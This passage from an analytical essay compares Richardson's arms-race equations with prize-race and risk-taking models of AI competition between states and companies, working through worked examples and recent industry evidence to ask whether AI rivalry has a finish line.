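With T = 3, the leading side starts by cutting 8 units a year. Its lead is gone after 15 months, but it keeps cutting for another 21 months. Hill's version with delays overshoots in the same way, and in both only the gap between the two sides is unstable. The average of the two levels stays at 50, and would return there after a disturbance as long as T was below 10 years.

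A threshold of 2.5 years is close to the time it takes to build a large data centre, but the calculation assumes that each side ignores the effect of its own building until the period is over. If each side instead holds only its estimate of the rival fixed during the period, and slows down as its own stock grows, the bracket becomes 1.6e^(−0.5T) − 0.6. This never falls below −0.6, so the race is stable for any T.

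The calculation also assumes that each side makes all its decisions on the same day, but a large company has many projects at different stages. If each project's rate is fixed for T years and the starting dates are spread evenly, the total rate reflects an average of all the decisions made in the past T years. This staggering smooths the total and also makes the race steadier, so that it stays stable until T reaches π²/(2(a + k)), or about 6.2 years.

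Companies can also change their plans partway through a buildup. Epoch AI expects investors to expand in stages and check the returns before paying for the next stage. Many of the largest sites consist of several buildings, and an owner can stop before building them all. So jumps in AI spending are probably not, by themselves, a serious objection to Richardson's equations.

### When being first matters

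A more serious objection is that a race can have a prize for the winner. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, compare two nuclear races. Once the United States and the Soviet Union both had nuclear weapons, each extra warhead added less than the one before. But in the race to build the first bomb, a country that had almost succeeded had gained very little, and its capability changed suddenly when it made the last breakthrough.

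Vally Koubi's *Military Technology Races* (1999) models a contest of the second sort, in which two states compete to develop a better weapon instead of piling up existing ones. How much each state spends on research depends on its position in the race. Economists use the same type of model for companies competing for a patent.

A race with only two stages shows how effort can vary. Suppose that each state needs two breakthroughs, and the first to make both wins a prize worth 100. A state that spends 50u² a year makes u breakthroughs a year on average. The way to solve this is to start at the end. Let V be the value of being in the race when both states need one more breakthrough. Each chooses u to maximise u(100 − V) − 50u², so

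u = (100 − V)/100

The rival makes its own breakthrough at the same rate, and the state then loses V. In equilibrium the expected gains and losses balance:

u(100 − V) − 50u² − uV = 0

Together these give u = 2/3 and V = 33, so each state spends about 22 a year. The same method gives the earlier stages.

| Breakthroughs still needed | First state spends | Second state spends |
|---|---|---|
| Two each | 6.4 | 6.4 |
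| First needs one, second needs two | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| One each | 22 | 22 |

When the first state moves ahead, the second halves its spending because it now has less chance of winning. If the second state catches up, the first triples its spending. In Richardson's model, a state would arm faster in both cases because its rival has advanced. Fitting his equations to this race would therefore give a negative reaction coefficient in the first case and a positive one in the second.

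The numbers are invented, but a larger or smaller prize would produce the same pattern. If the loser also lost 100, doubling the stakes, every figure in the table would be four times as large. The pattern depends on second place getting no reward, because a state that gained something from every advance would have less reason to give up when it fell behind.

A prize can have this effect even without stages. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a single contest in which each developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. Their model also includes spending on safety and the risk of a disaster. Leave those out, let performance rise in proportion to spending, and set the prize at 100. A developer whose rival spends y then does best by spending

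x = √(100y) − y

If the rival spends 9, the best reply is to spend 21. The best reply rises to 25 when the rival spends 25, then falls to 16 when the rival spends 64. Richardson's reaction term is a straight line, so it cannot rise and then fall.

### Racing to use a dangerous technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be the first to use a powerful technology. Their knowledge grows by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up or take the lead. In each period, a state can either wait and learn more or use some version of the technology. A more capable version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

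The states in this model choose when to stop waiting and how much danger to accept, not how fast to build. Their choices depend on how far one is ahead and how much each would hate to see the other win, which the model calls enmity. If enmity is moderate or the gap is large, the state that is behind holds back unless it catches up. If enmity is high and the gap is small, it cuts corners on safety because that is its only chance of winning. If it then draws level, the shared risk falls.

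Stafford and colleagues also find that making the technology safer can increase the total risk, because states respond by using more dangerous versions of it. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements reduce the risk.

Richardson's equations don't capture this kind of danger. Two states could have the same arms levels, growth rates and grievances in two different years and still face very different risks, because in one of those years the trailing state was just close enough to gamble. The model has its own weakness, which is that enmity is about as hard to measure as grievance.

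Richardson's remedies were disarmament and trade. Stafford and Trager instead propose that the leader share some of its discoveries in return for the other state's agreement not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Paying the other state to stay out would not work, because once the leader was far enough ahead, it would have no reason to keep paying. Sharing knowledge keeps the other state close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. When the prize is large, such a bargain is possible only if the gap between the states is neither too large nor too small.

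### A boundary between containment and runaway

A continuous model can also contain a point of no return. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, describe attackers who use AI against the financial system and defenders who remove the weaknesses that attackers could exploit. Let A be the attackers' capability and P the amount of prevention that the defenders have built up:

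dA/dt = A(μe^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = π − ξA

Attackers' capability grows at rate μ and decays at rate δ, and prevention slows the growth because it leaves less to attack. Defenders add prevention at a constant rate π (not the number 3.14), while attackers open new weaknesses at rate ξ per unit of capability. The parameter θ measures how effective prevention is.

Neither quantity changes when A = π/ξ and P = ln(μ/δ)/θ. With Nagaraj and Lee's illustrative values, this point is A = 0.6 and P = 1.61. It is unstable and lies on the boundary between two outcomes. Either prevention keeps growing and the attackers' capability dies away, or prevention runs out and capability grows without limit.

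Richardson's equations can produce the same kind of boundary. In the earlier example, the starting levels of two contented countries decided whether they disarmed or raced. Near the unstable point, Nagaraj and Lee's equations are Richardson's, with no fatigue and reaction coefficients of −0.06 and −0.5. This is the case of mutual denial, which ends with one side dominant.

A jump matters much more near such a boundary, where one release can decide the outcome even if everything before and after it is smooth. Suppose prevention is at 1.8, the attackers' capability is at 0.55, and the defenders are winning. If a new AI model suddenly raises capability to 0.7, prevention would have to be at about 1.9 to contain it, so the attackers now win. In a stable Richardson race, the effects of the same jump would fade.

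Nagaraj and Lee also treat one kind of defence as a jump. Defenders can sometimes remove a weakness entirely, for example by deleting a tool that could do irreversible damage. The equations above leave this out because it only has to be done once. Neither side in the equations chooses its effort or tries to finish first, so the equations describe a tipping point, not a race for a prize. The values are illustrative, and nobody has measured how far the real financial system is from the boundary.

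### What would tell the models apart

The models disagree most about a side that is losing ground.

| Event | Richardson's equations | Race for a prize |
|---|---|---|
| The rival pulls far ahead | The side behind builds faster | The side behind may give up |
| The side behind catches up | The leader builds faster | The leader builds faster, above all near the goal |
| One side reaches the goal | The other keeps reacting to its level | Both stop spending on that goal |

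The panic over DeepSeek's R1 can't be used to choose between the two models, because both predict more American effort when Americans learn that a follower is closer than they had thought. A better test is what Chinese developers do when they learn that they are further behind than they had thought. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) notes that a state that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, as in Richardson's model, but that a state that learns it is far behind may concede. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos was news of that kind, but Tencent's and Alibaba's spending moved in opposite directions afterwards, which fits neither prediction well.

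Chinese firms' spending grew several-fold between 2023 and 2025 while China's share of the world's compute fell. The firms had not given up, which is mild evidence against a race in which only first place counts. But Chinese models stayed within months of the best American ones, so the firms may not have thought they were losing.

A proper test would need research spending separated from the cost of serving customers, dated measures of the gap in capability, and companies' own forecasts of how close they were to whatever they regarded as the goal. If spending surged as those forecasts shortened, with no change in a rival's position, that would be good evidence for a prize. Without the forecasts, a researcher could explain any surge by saying that the company must have thought it was close.

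### Whether there is a finish line

AI progress may be gradual. Stafford and Trager accept that AI research brings immediate benefits throughout the economy, and that these near-term gains may diminish, though less steeply than those from extra warheads. They place the possible tipping point further ahead, at an AI that could improve itself. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much effort it would take to build one, or whether it would then improve very much.

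So far, no release has ended the competition. ChatGPT gave OpenAI a long lead in public attention, but Google, Anthropic and others later built comparable models. Distillation and published models help followers catch up, which makes being first less valuable. A company in second place also still has customers, unlike the loser of a patent race. If this pattern holds, a continuous model of the rivalry is the better choice.

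Many small prizes would also look much like continuous progress, just as many data centres add up to a total that looks smooth. Each prize may be a few months of extra profits for the company that is first to a new ability, until its competitors match it. But such a company would care about the gap between itself and its competitors, so the rivalry or lead-seeking version of Richardson's equations would be the closest fit.

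The record to date cannot rule out a finish line that nobody has reached. If AI took over most AI research and returns increased, a lead of a few months could become decisive, and the smooth growth before that point would have given little warning. Even if there were no finish line, companies that expected the winner to take everything would spend as if they were racing for a prize, as long as they believed this.
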